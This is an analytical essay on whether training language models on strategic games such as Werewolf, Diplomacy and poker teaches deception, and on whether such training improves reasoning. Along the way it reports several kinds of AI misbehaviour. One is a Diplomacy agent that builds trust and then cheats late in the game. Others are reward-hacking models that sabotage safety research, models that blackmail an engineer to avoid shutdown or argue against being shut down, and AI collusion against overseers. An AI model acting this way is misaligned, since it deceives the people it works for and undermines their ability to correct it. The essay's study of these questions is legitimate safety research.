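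To check whether game training makes matters worse, researchers could in principle compare how often a model recognises tests, and how much it changes its behaviour when it does, before and after the training. But if the games also taught the model to conceal this better, the comparison would understate the damage.

### The recipe and the weights

A developer can keep a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) secret, but the training method is often published in a paper, and after that it can't be made secret again.

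Starace and colleagues make this point about a Werewolf agent that Xu and colleagues built in three steps. Xu's team first sorted the things players say into a limited number of strategies. They then used a form of counterfactual regret minimization, the method behind the poker programs, to work out how often to use each strategy. Finally, they trained a language model to speak accordingly. As a werewolf, the agent claims false roles and invents the results of investigations. Starace and colleagues consider the process transferable "even if the specific trained weights are not". The process is more dangerous than the weights in the sense that a swindler could follow the same three steps with different data and a different score.

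Critics don't worry equally about every game. Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker at an elite level, bluffs by choosing from a fixed list of legal bids, and the rules settle every challenge. Its method has little use where people talk freely and no rule reveals who was lying. By this reasoning, poker played only through bets is much less worrying than Werewolf or Diplomacy.

Their own research shows that deception need not involve much lying. They built a character for a text-based role-playing game that infers what a player wants, inverts that profile, and gives advice suited to the inverted one. About 96% of its successful deceptions relied on true statements and misleading framing, so fact-checking would have missed nearly all of them. However, the character shifted players' behaviour by only 7.3 percentage points on average, and the players were themselves language models.

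Some early critics of Cicero had a similar worry. In 2022 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern likened the project to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it, and saw "not many realistic, beneficial applications for this work". Others in the discussion replied that Cicero applied familiar methods to a new game and so offered little that was new. Park and colleagues side with the critics, arguing that even a system built for a single game needs oversight because the research behind it can feed into later deceptive products. They also expect AI to make fraud more personal and cheaper to carry out in bulk. Starace and colleagues draw the milder conclusion that safeguards should grow with what a method could enable.

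The recipe matters only if it gives scammers something they lack. They already use ordinary AI tools to clone voices and write phishing emails, and the basic algorithms for game training are public. To measure the difference, researchers could give two teams the same open model, give only one team the recipe, and compare how many volunteers each team deceives. Defenders might also benefit from the research. *The evolution of deception* proposes artificial agents that understand deception well enough to counter deceptive agents online.

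This argument applies more to publication than to training. A developer could train a strategic model and keep the method private, but it could then no longer claim to be building the skill in the open for everyone's benefit.

### Rivals who follow

Skill at bargaining is partly relative, so developers could easily end up racing to improve it. If untrained agents evenly split the £2,000 between the seller's and buyer's limits, each side gets £1,000. If strategic training then lets one side's agent capture an extra £500, that side gets £1,500 and the other gets £500. The other side's developer now has to train its agent too, which brings both sides back to £1,000. Such gains cancel out, which Dafoe and colleagues found reassuring, but both developers have now paid for the training and accepted whatever risks come with it, and neither customer is better off.

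Bengio and colleagues make the general version of this argument. They write that competition between companies and between countries selects for AI that is more agentic and therefore more dangerous, and that "the only solution to such tragic “games” is global coordination". The premise is that one developer's decision changes what the others do.

Critics usually reject that premise, arguing that if rivals will train strategic models regardless, a careful developer who holds back only leaves the skill to less careful ones. This claim is partly empirical, and the record of past releases could help test it. Restraint by the leader would delay others if developers mostly adopt strategic training soon after a rival shows off the results, but would have very little effect if they adopt it independently. Even then, the argument shows only that holding back unilaterally is ineffective, and Bengio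 is asking for an agreement.

Bengio is also less confident than he used to be that careful people do much good by working at frontier AI companies. In October 2026, in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, he urged researchers there to quit and said he had once told himself that others would fix the risks in time.

### A predictor with no stake in winning

As an alternative, Bengio proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, an organisation in Montreal, to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The system takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true. In the 2025 proposal, even a chess program counts as goal-directed, because it prefers winning to losing. A model rewarded for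 winning at poker is therefore the kind of system Bengio wants to avoid. He still expects Scientist AI to understand that people lie, because it can model liars without lying itself.

The 2026 version by Bengio and colleagues describes how training would achieve this. Developers would never reward a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it, which rules out rewarding the system for winning. They would also label the training data to separate what people claimed from what is true. If a Werewolf player announces that she is the Seer, the data would record that she said so, and the system would have to infer her actual role. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail would estimate how much the answer raises the probability of harm compared with staying silent, and would withhold it if the increase is too large.

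Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible predictors do that, and nothing in the training rewards it. The assumptions are the weak point. The paper lists requirements for the labelling step but gives no finished algorithm. The proof also doesn't cover misuse, and a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a wider system, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

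The proposal is most relevant to the claim that models must practise manipulation to guard against it. Park and colleagues describe a system that learned, without playing, to identify six persuasion techniques in recordings of Werewolf games and to predict how the games would end. A predictor like this might learn to spot swindles the same way. It would be less useful to someone selling a car, who needs an agent that makes offers. Bengio and colleagues would have separate code that engineers can inspect take the actions, with the predictor checking each one for harm. They haven't shown that this arrangement could bargain well.

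## The case for training it only under restrictions

A middle position between training strategic reasoning freely and refusing to train it is that developers may train it if they control which strategic skills a model learns and how it learns them. Some proposed restrictions change the game so that lying or fighting no longer gives the model an advantage, while others keep the game the same and try to limit what the model learns from it.

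### Making honesty pay

Promises in Diplomacy are not binding, so a player who breaks one is penalized only if the other players respond. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues tested whether agents could keep one another honest. They took programs that played Diplomacy without communicating and gave them two ways to make agreements about the coming turn.

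Under the simpler method, two agents make peace if both propose it. Neither may then move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold the other's supply centres, or help another unit do so. Under the second method, each agent offers every other agent one contract that fixes all the moves both will make next turn. Each agent then picks one contract from those it has offered or received, and a contract takes effect only if both parties pick it. Greedy offers are therefore usually less likely to take effect than fairer ones.

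To find good offers, the agents simulate the next turn under many possible contracts and estimate each side's chance of winning. They look for the contract with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal, which game theorists call the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose one contract raises the proposer's chance of winning by 6 percentage points and the partner's by 1, while another raises both by 3. The products are 6 and 9, so the agent chooses the second.

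Agreements helped a great deal as long as agents had to keep them. Agents that could sign full contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate, and agents that could only make peace won up to 56% more often. Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their agreements. The more sophisticated cheats signed a contract and then made whatever move would be best if their partner kept it. They won two to three times as often as the honest agents.

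One defence is to stop negotiating with a cheat for the rest of the game. A stronger one is to punish it. After another player breaks an agreement, a "sanctioning agent" chooses the move with the highest value of:

own chance of winning − α × the cheat's chance of winning

The researchers set α to 1, so a move's score is the agent's chance of winning minus the cheat's. Suppose one move would leave the agent with a 20% chance and the cheat with 25%, and another would leave them with 18% and 15%. The first scores −0.05 and the second +0.03, so the agent picks the second, giving up two percentage points of its own chances to reduce the cheat's by ten. When most players were sanctioning agents, the cheats won less often than the sanctioning agents did.

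Kramár and colleagues also optimised a cheating agent to play against six sanctioning agents. They tuned how large the gain from breaking an agreement had to be, and how weak the others' ability to retaliate had to be, before it would cheat. The best version kept at least 99.7% of its agreements and won only 1% to 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents. But when it cheated in games with peace agreements, it did so late, on average at turn 82 of 101, and it won 53% of those games.

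This is close to what Bengio and colleagues fear from deals with a misaligned AI. Punishment made cheating a losing strategy for most of the game, so the optimised agent waited to cheat until it could gain from it. A developer who trains a model this way therefore can't treat a long record of kept promises as proof of honesty, and should test the model in situations where nobody can retaliate.

The method also depends on catching broken promises. Kramár and colleagues' contracts covered only the next turn's moves, so a program could check them immediately. A car seller's false claim that another buyer has just called is much harder to check. Punishing others also puts an agent at a disadvantage, and the researchers found that agents that kept learning might stop punishing or start cheating. They suggest supplementing punishment with repeated games against the same opponents, or with reputations.

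### Making cooperation pay

Sanctions don't change the aim of Diplomacy, which only one player can win. The game is zero-sum across all seven players, so whatever allies gain, other players lose. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the scoring. The game ends after a fixed number of years, nobody wins outright, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible. Each year, players earn one point for every supply centre they hold beyond the number of military units they keep. A player with six centres earns four points that year if they keep two units, and none if they keep six.

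Everyone can therefore do well by disarming, but others can easily seize a disarmed player's centres. For a simplified map with at least six players, Mukobi and colleagues proved that there is an equilibrium in which each player takes one neutral centre and then disbands its units in the first winter. If a player breaks the arrangement, the others rearm and seize that player's centres. Disarming earlier is better for everyone than disarming later. But the arrangement fails if players disarm two years before the end, because a cheat can then seize undefended centres too late for the others to respond.

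GPT-4 and several other language models of the time played the full game using prompts and no extra training. They took far fewer centres from one another than in ordinary Diplomacy. GPT-4 and Claude 2 did better for the group than random play, but several weaker models did not.

The language models were also easy to exploit. Mukobi and colleagues built an opponent that played like the GPT-4 agent until the other players had largely disarmed, then switched to a program trained on ordinary Diplomacy and started conquering. Even a single such opponent could profit. The language models were "extremely dovish and credulous", and kept attributing peaceful motives to the attacker long after the attacks began.

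The study shows that the same models behave differently under different payoffs, which is encouraging. But the researchers trained none of these models on the new game, so the study doesn't show that such training would make a model more cooperative afterwards. The training might only teach the model to be peaceful whenever a scoring rule rewards peace.

### Whether cooperation and coercion come apart

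Cooperative AI researchers hope to go further and advance cooperative skills faster than the skills that undermine cooperation, an approach called differential development. Mukobi and colleagues apply this idea by favoring games in which skilled play depends more on abilities that help all players than on betrayal or deals at others' expense. These abilities include finding plans that no one can improve on without hurting someone else, designing contracts that people will keep, and settling disputes over which good plan to adopt. Dafoe and colleagues, as noted earlier, doubted that developers could train such skills without also training coercion.

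The Diplomacy experiments by Kramár and colleagues give some support to that doubt. The cheating agents used the same trained networks and much the same simulations as the honest ones, and differed mainly in considering moves that their contracts ruled out. An agent that can predict what a partner will do under an agreement can also work out how to exploit a partner who keeps it. The disarmament equilibrium likewise requires players who can organise an attack on a cheat, and such players can also threaten an innocent one.

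Mukobi and colleagues first tried prompting language models to exploit other players, but this worked significantly worse than using a program trained on ordinary Diplomacy. So competitive training can add exploitative skill that a general model lacks, and a developer who avoids competitive games may avoid adding it. I think the evidence favours choosing games carefully, but I don't expect any choice to produce a model that can only cooperate.

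Cooperation can also harm people outside the group. Mukobi and colleagues say it is unclear how to build cooperative skill without also helping AI systems collude against the people overseeing them. A game doesn't penalise such collusion if all its players are AIs and its score counts only their welfare.

### Training only the detectives

In a hidden-role game such as Werewolf, a developer can train the model only as a villager and have a separate model play the werewolves. The villager would practise spotting inconsistent stories and would never be rewarded for framing an innocent player. There is also some evidence that skills learned in roles that involve detecting deception transfer better than skills learned in roles that involve deceiving others.

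However, villagers lie too. A Seer who reveals its role may be killed that night, so a skilled Seer often hides it, and an ordinary villager may pretend to be the Seer to draw the attack. If the reward depends only on winning, training reinforces those lies whenever the village wins. A developer could subtract points for false claims, since the game program records everyone's role, but the program would still have to detect the claims in ordinary speech, and it would miss a Seer who hides its role by staying silent.

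The other difficulty is that a model that learns what gives liars away can use that knowledge to lie better. A developer could measure this by having the model play as a werewolf before and after it is trained as a villager. If it became much better at both roles, the restriction would have done little to limit its ability to deceive, though it might still have limited its tendency to do so. The villager also needs opponents that keep improving, so the developer may end up training a skilled deceiver anyway, though it would not have to release that model.

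### Marking the game as a game

Inoculation prompting is meant to limit how far bad behaviour rewarded in training carries over into later use. During training, the developer adds an instruction that requests or permits the behaviour, then removes the instruction when the model goes into use. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on answers that are all in Spanish and all in capital letters. If the training prompts include "You always speak in Spanish", the model later writes in capitals but still answers in English. Because the instruction already leads the model to answer in Spanish, training does less to change its default language.

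Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested the method on a more serious problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it learned to cheat, it would also sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious people. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

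This closely parallels game training, where the model also learns a rewarded form of trickery that the developer wants to confine to one setting. A Werewolf prompt may already provide some inoculation, since it tells the model that it is a werewolf and that werewolves hide their identity. The developer could state outright that misleading other players is acceptable in this game and nowhere else.

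Anthropic's constitution, a document setting out how Claude should behave, makes a similar distinction. Its honesty rules cover sincere assertions, in which Claude says in its own voice that something is true. They exempt performative assertions, which both speakers know don't directly express Claude's own views, such as the arguments in a persuasive essay a user requested. A werewolf claiming to be a villager is plausibly giving a performance, because everyone at the table has agreed to a game in which some players lie, but an agent that tells a car buyer about an imaginary rival offer is lying to someone who has made no such agreement.

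Both approaches rely on the model recognising which situation it is in. In fictional test scenarios, older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the models took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories do. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model that has learned to deceive only in games could similarly deceive a real customer if it mistakes the job for a game or a user falsely tells it that everyone is playing.

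Small changes to training text can also have unexpected effects. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics answers that ended in a box. The model then boxed 10% of its answers to other questions. This rose to 95% when the training answers included a sentence saying that the model always boxed its final answer. It also rose to 63% when they included a sentence unrelated to boxes, which the researchers can't explain. The experiment didn't test inoculation, because it added the sentences to the answers and inoculation uses instructions. Still, developers should measure how far a behaviour spreads and not assume that a well-worded sentence has contained it.

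### Teaching principles alongside the skill

Another approach is to give the model good general principles and rely on them to govern how it uses its strategic skill. Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of doing this after the blackmail results. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down opportunities to misbehave, in scenarios much like the tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about the AI's ethics and values, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

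In the most efficient training data, users asked for advice about situations where they, rather than an AI, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gave a considered answer in line with the constitution. Training on this data cut misbehaviour to about zero with roughly a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like scenarios. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

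The researchers also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment on smaller Claude models, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through further reinforcement learning. That is encouraging for teaching principles before games, but this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that encourages cheating, and training on Werewolf is much closer to that case because the game rewards deception by design.

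In December 2026, Lindsey gave a less hopeful account from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to check whether a principle is guiding what they do.

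Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, provide some evidence on the other side. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are compatible with Lindsey's. All ten problems had public tests, so the agents could measure their progress, whereas a general improvement in character has to hold in situations that nobody has thought to test. Deception that spreads from a game to an unforeseen kind of work would appear in just such a situation, so I would give Lindsey's warning more weight here.

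Explanations can also strengthen bad traits. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small model to argue against being shut down, and the trait was strongest when the training answers gave explicit reasons for the model's survival. Training on a werewolf's turns could have the same effect if they explain why misleading the villagers is a good idea. In another experiment, on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, they found that later training on harmless examples could erase the effects of alignment training while leaving the model's abilities intact. A developer who teaches principles first and games second therefore needs to repeat the alignment tests after the games. Mixing the two kinds of training might work better, but that also needs testing.

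### What has been tried on capable models

Inoculation and training on principles have the best evidence from capable general models, and Anthropic has used its principle-based methods in every production Claude model since Opus 4.5. But the main experiments used coding tasks and fictional dilemmas. The evidence from strategic games is weaker because Kramár and colleagues used specialised Diplomacy programs that exchanged formal contracts, Mukobi and colleagues prompted general models from 2023 without training them, and He and colleagues trained small open models on hidden-role games.

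The most useful next experiment would train copies of one capable model on the same hidden-role game, with and without inoculation and training on principles, and compare how often each copy misleads people in ordinary work. The comparison should include tasks where the model would benefit from lying and has no reason to expect to be caught.

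## Does training on games improve reasoning elsewhere?

A developer who doesn't care whether a model can bluff or bargain might still train it on games such as poker if that were a cheap way to improve its reasoning in mathematics and science. The strategic skill would then be a side effect. Several groups have reported such gains since 2025. Some small models do improve, but it is much less clear that the strategic part of the games is responsible, or that a more capable model would benefit too.

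### From poker to mathematics

The best-known result comes from SPIRAL, a self-play method by Liu and colleagues. They trained a model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game in which two players trade wood and gold. In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, each player puts in one chip, gets one card and can then bet one more chip. The model saw no mathematics problems during this training. The researchers then tested it on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering graduate-level science and other academic subjects. For comparison, they trained models to imitate 25,000 winning games by Qwen3-32B, a larger model. The table gives average scores in per cent.

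| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The numbers in the names give each model's size in billions of parameters. A base model hasn't had the further training that makes it a useful assistant. The two Qwen3 base models gained about 10 percentage points, the source of the paper's headline figure of "up to 10%". The Llama model, which already followed instructions, gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which already had training in reasoning, gained 1.4. Self-play produced larger gains than imitation every time, but imitation alone still gave the smaller Qwen3 model 5.7 points, compared with 10.5 from self-play. Some of the gain from imitation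 may have come from copying how a larger model reasons, whatever the subject.

Liu and colleagues think models learn habits from the games that carry over to mathematics. For example, a Kuhn poker player who holds the jack and faces a bet can compare two cases. Folding loses the one chip already in the pot, while calling loses two because the jack is the lowest card. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis like this appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Calculations of expected value (the average result of a choice, weighted by probability) appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These counts are consistent with the explanation but don't establish it, because working through cases is a standard way to solve mathematics problems, and a base model might do it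 more often after any training that rewards careful reasoning.

The evidence on what each game contributed is mixed. Training on poker alone brought the smaller Qwen3 model to 43.4, only 1.1 points below its score after training on all three games. When models trained on a single game played one another at new games, each had the highest win rate of the three at the new game most like the one it had trained on. The tic-tac-toe specialist won 56.0% of its Snake games, the poker specialist won 91.7% at a dice game, and the negotiation specialist won 55.8% at Truth and Deception.

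This pattern mostly disappeared against Gemini-2.0-Flash, a Google model. The base model won 49.6% of its games of Truth and Deception, and the three specialists won between 79.9% and 82.8%, so training on tic-tac-toe helped almost as much as training on negotiation. An instruction-tuned model without this game training averaged 57.6% across six games, close to the 59.5% averaged by the model trained on all three games.

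Training against a fixed opponent worked less well than self-play. A model that trained against random moves collapsed. Another, trained against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to 62.5% of them, but its reasoning improved less than under self-play. Liu and colleagues infer that it had learned to exploit this one opponent's weaknesses. In self-play the opponent improved too, so the model's win rate against a slightly earlier copy of itself stayed just above 50%.

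Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* when they varied the strength of a model's opponents. Very weak and very strong opponents produced one-sided games with little variety, and self-play gave the best results. They measured only win rates in games, so their study supports self-play as a way to learn games but doesn't show whether it improves mathematical reasoning.

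Self-play can also damage reasoning. When Liu and colleagues removed SPIRAL's separate average scores for the two player positions, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the win

A model can win at poker by remembering that a king beats a queen, which is no use in mathematics, or by listing cases and comparing their expected values, which is. A win-or-lose reward treats the two alike. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, therefore had GPT-4 read a sample of the games and score the reasoning. One score, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is. Another, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it deepens and adapts as the game goes on. The advantage used in training becomes:

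new advantage = game advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

A win worth +1 rises to +1.2 if the reasoning gets top marks on both scores, φ and ψ, and falls to zero if both scores are zero. Oddly, a loss worth −1 becomes −0.8 with top marks but zero if both scores are zero, so after a loss, training discourages good reasoning more than narrow reasoning.

This method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on the eight benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used from 33.1 to 43.3. Feng and colleagues also reran SPIRAL with its official code, and the model reached only 37.5, a gain of 4.4 points and less than half the gain Liu and colleagues reported. Noise may explain some of the difference, because two of the benchmarks are competition papers with 30 problems each. On one of them, the rise from 10% to 20% that Feng and colleagues report amounts to three more problems solved.

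The single-game results are more relevant to safety. Training on tic-tac-toe alone brought the average to 40.7, poker alone to 42.0 and negotiation alone to 40.4. Tic-tac-toe has no hidden information and no opportunity to lie, yet training on it produced about three quarters of the total gain. The method also loses one of the main advantages of games, a score that nobody has to judge.

SPIRAL's games are all zero-sum. *MARSHAL* (2025) extended self-play to both cooperative and competitive games, and its models improved at reasoning tasks and at games they hadn't trained on. If cooperative games alone could produce these gains, developers would have even less reason to use games that reward misleading others.

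A language model may not need to compete in games itself to gain reasoning skill from them. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained separate programs to play board games by searching ahead. They turned the programs' records into written examples showing the chosen move, a plausible alternative and the likely reply, then trained language models on those examples. Qwen3-4B-Base's score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, although the size of the gain varied by model.

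### Gains on strategic tasks

Wang and colleagues tested whether training on two games improved performance in seven game-theory scenarios, such as auctions and dividing up money. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B on Taboo and their cooperative object-guessing game, using their method, Foresight Policy Optimization, which accounts for how the other player will adapt. Llama's average score across the seven scenarios rose from about 52 to 60.1 and Qwen's from about 58 to 64.3. (The paper prints a lower average for the untrained Qwen model, which doesn't match its scores for the individual scenarios.) Standard reinforcement learning on the same games reached 56.7 and 62.1, so the foresight term added 3.4 and 2.2 points. The gains were uneven, and Llama's auction score fell by more than half.

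Unlike the mathematics studies, this study also compares strategic games with a non-strategic one. Some models were trained only to imitate recorded games, without reinforcement learning. For Llama, imitating 20 Questions, which requires deduction but not outguessing an opponent, raised the average to 55.2, while the two strategic games raised it to 57.2. For Qwen, 20 Questions lowered the average to 55.1, while the strategic games raised it to 61.0. Strategic games therefore seem to teach something about strategic tasks that a non-strategic game doesn't, though the difference was small for Llama.

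### Where the learning stops

Small language models make little progress with chess. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on chess puzzles. One version of the training rewarded only the best move, while another graded each move by a strong chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after it. The graded reward usually worked better, but every model levelled off at 25% to 30% of puzzles solved. Chess programs rated 1800, the level of a strong club player, solve 66.5%. Training the models first on 1,000 explanations by OpenAI's o3 didn't raise the limit.

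The models knew too little chess to use the reward. Given a position and one to five moves, none of them could correctly write out the resulting position. Hwang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what a model has already picked up from text. They didn't test transfer to other subjects, but their conclusion suggests another explanation for SPIRAL's results. Training on poker may have drawn out mathematical ability that the base models already had, in which case other kinds of training could draw it out too.

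A similar doubt applies to strategic reasoning itself, because a model can recall the answer to a famous game without being able to work it out. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing the games' names and stories. It gave Qwen3.5-9B random payoff tables for two-player zero-sum games and asked how often each player should choose each action.

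They scored answers by exploitability, which is how much the two players could gain in total by switching to their best replies. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One wins a dollar from the other if they match and loses a dollar if they differ. In equilibrium, both show heads half the time. Suppose the model's answer has the first player showing heads 65% of the time and the second 50%. The second player could then gain an average of 30 cents a round by switching to the best reply. Dividing that by twice the range of payoffs (2 × $2) gives a score of 0.075. Scores below 0.10 count as successes.

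The model did well on familiar named games. On the anonymous ones, with four attempts at each, it succeeded 34% of the time with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Adding solved examples to the prompt made it do worse. Nie and colleagues then trained it only on games with two or three actions. After learning to imitate a solver's answers, it succeeded on 61% of five-action games. Reinforcement learning that rewarded low exploitability averaged 37% across three runs, which ranged from 14% to 58%. Always choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome succeeds 28% of the time without any training.

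So the trained model had learned some real computation, which extended to games larger than those it was trained on. It failed almost completely at twelve actions, but table size wasn't the whole problem. The solver-trained model still solved 95% of three-action games after the researchers padded them to twelve with actions that no sensible player would choose. It could discard bad options but couldn't handle many good ones at once. The study doesn't test whether the training helps outside payoff tables, but it gives a reason for caution about the gains that Wang and colleagues report, since their seven scenarios are classics that a model may partly know from its training data.

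### Would other training do as well?

Scores on some benchmarks are easy to raise, and a base model may improve just by learning to reason at length and put its answer where the grader checks for it. Liu and colleagues' experiment with random opponents addresses part of this worry. Random play produces rewards that carry little useful information, and the model trained on them collapsed, so not every reward is enough to produce the improvement. But the experiment doesn't rule out that informative rewards from subjects other than games would also produce it.

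Liu and colleagues mainly compare SPIRAL with the untrained model, with imitation and with fixed opponents, and Feng and colleagues compare their method with the untrained model and SPIRAL. Neither group reports what the same computing power would have achieved if spent on mathematics or code. SPIRAL's run on the smaller Qwen3 model took about 25 hours on eight high-end processors, or 200 processor-hours. If 200 processor-hours of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised the same model's average by 15 points, compared with 10 from games, that would be a reason to choose mathematics.

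Games might still be useful if they were cheaper or if good mathematics problems ran out. Liu and colleagues originally argued for games because they don't need experts to write questions. But this advantage isn't specific to strategic games. Liu and colleagues cite ViGaL, in which a model trained on visual and spatial games with no other player also improved at mathematics.

### What a frontier model would gain

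In the studies that report model sizes, the models that improved have at most 14 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger and have already had a great deal of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, so the closest comparison in SPIRAL is the DeepSeek model, which already had training in reasoning and gained 1.4 points. Feng and colleagues suggest that models with more training gain less because they have less room to improve. That doesn't fit the Llama model, which started at 23.9, the lowest score in SPIRAL's table, and still gained only 2.0 points. Earlier training may already have taught it most of what these games teach. Liu and colleagues saw the gains level off during longer training, so playing the same games for longer is unlikely to help much.

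Molfetta and colleagues report that frontier models fall well short of perfect play at board games, and that models that play better also tend to do better on hard academic questions. A supporter could cite the first finding as evidence that these models still have something to learn from games. But general ability could easily explain both the better play and the better answers. To show that games improve reasoning, a developer has to train a model on games and see whether its other scores rise.

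A safety case therefore can't claim better general reasoning as a benefit unique to strategic games. It can claim a moderate gain for a small base model, but training on tic-tac-toe and records of board games provides much of that gain without rewarding bluffing. The benefit most likely to be specific to strategic games is better performance on strategic tasks, the ability whose safety is in dispute. To test for a broader benefit, a developer could train three copies of a frontier model with equal computing power. One would train only on mathematics and code, the second would spend a tenth of its training on board games, and the third would spend that tenth on poker and negotiation. The broader claim would hold up if the third copy clearly did best on reasoning tests unrelated to games.

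## Does playing well require deceiving?

In Werewolf, a werewolf who tells the truth about its role loses, so training a model to win as a werewolf means training it to mislead. Other games leave players more choice. A poker player can make a weak hand look strong by betting on it, while a Diplomacy player can lie, tell the truth or say nothing. A model rewarded for winning will learn more deception from games that depend more on it.

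### Why poker players bluff

Kuhn poker, the three-card game from SPIRAL's training, is small enough to work out by hand. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card from a king, a queen and a jack. The first player either checks (passes) or bets another chip. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the chip. If neither player folds, the higher card wins.

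Suppose the first player bets the jack with probability a and the king with probability b, and never bets the queen. The second player holds the queen and faces a bet. The pot now contains three chips, and calling costs one. The queen beats the jack but loses to the king, and the first player was equally likely to get either card. So:

average gain from calling = (3 × a − 1 × b) ÷ (a + b)

If b is less than 3a, calling is profitable, so a good opponent calls with every queen and bluffing with the jack loses an extra chip. If b is more than 3a, a good opponent folds every queen, and the first player could profit by bluffing more. The balance is at b = 3a, where calling and folding with a queen do equally well. A player who bets the jack 20% of the time should therefore bet the king 60% of the time, so that one bet in four is a bluff.

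Similar reasoning shows how often to call. A player who checks the jack loses one chip. Betting it loses two chips to a king. Against a queen, the bet loses two chips if the opponent calls and wins one if the opponent folds. If an opponent holding the queen calls one time in three, betting the jack also loses one chip on average. So bluffing earns no more than checking against a good opponent, but it gives that opponent a reason to call when the bettor has the king.

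The first player can actually avoid bluffing altogether. If a is zero, the first player checks every card, which does as well against perfect play as any other equilibrium strategy. (This still hides something, because the first player checks the king as though it were weak.)

The second player does need to bluff. In equilibrium, the second player responds to a check by betting every king and one jack in three, so again one bet in four is a bluff. This wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. If the second player never bluffs but otherwise plays as well as possible, a good opponent can safely fold every queen to a bet, and the second player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

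How much a model learns to bluff also depends on its opponents. Against someone who always folds a queen to a bet, betting the jack loses half a chip on average, while checking loses a whole chip. A model trained against such players would learn to bluff with every jack. Self-play discourages this, because the opposing copy of the model learns to call.

### Whether a bluff is deception

Park and colleagues count both Pluribus's poker bluffs and AlphaStar's feints as deception. AlphaStar is a DeepMind program that plays StarCraft II, a war game in which players can't see the whole map, and it learned to send troops to places it didn't intend to attack. The behavioural definition that Sahbane and colleagues used also seems to cover a successful bluff. A player who folds the queen acts as if the bettor had the king, but would have called if they had known the bettor had the jack.

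But in equilibrium, the player who folds correctly believes there is a one-in-four chance that the bettor has the jack. The bettor could announce this strategy in advance and lose nothing. By contrast, a car seller who invents rival offers needs the buyer not to know that they do this. Poker also limits bluffing, because the bettor loses an extra chip when the opponent calls a bluff, whereas a speaker who lies loses nothing unless someone finds out and responds.

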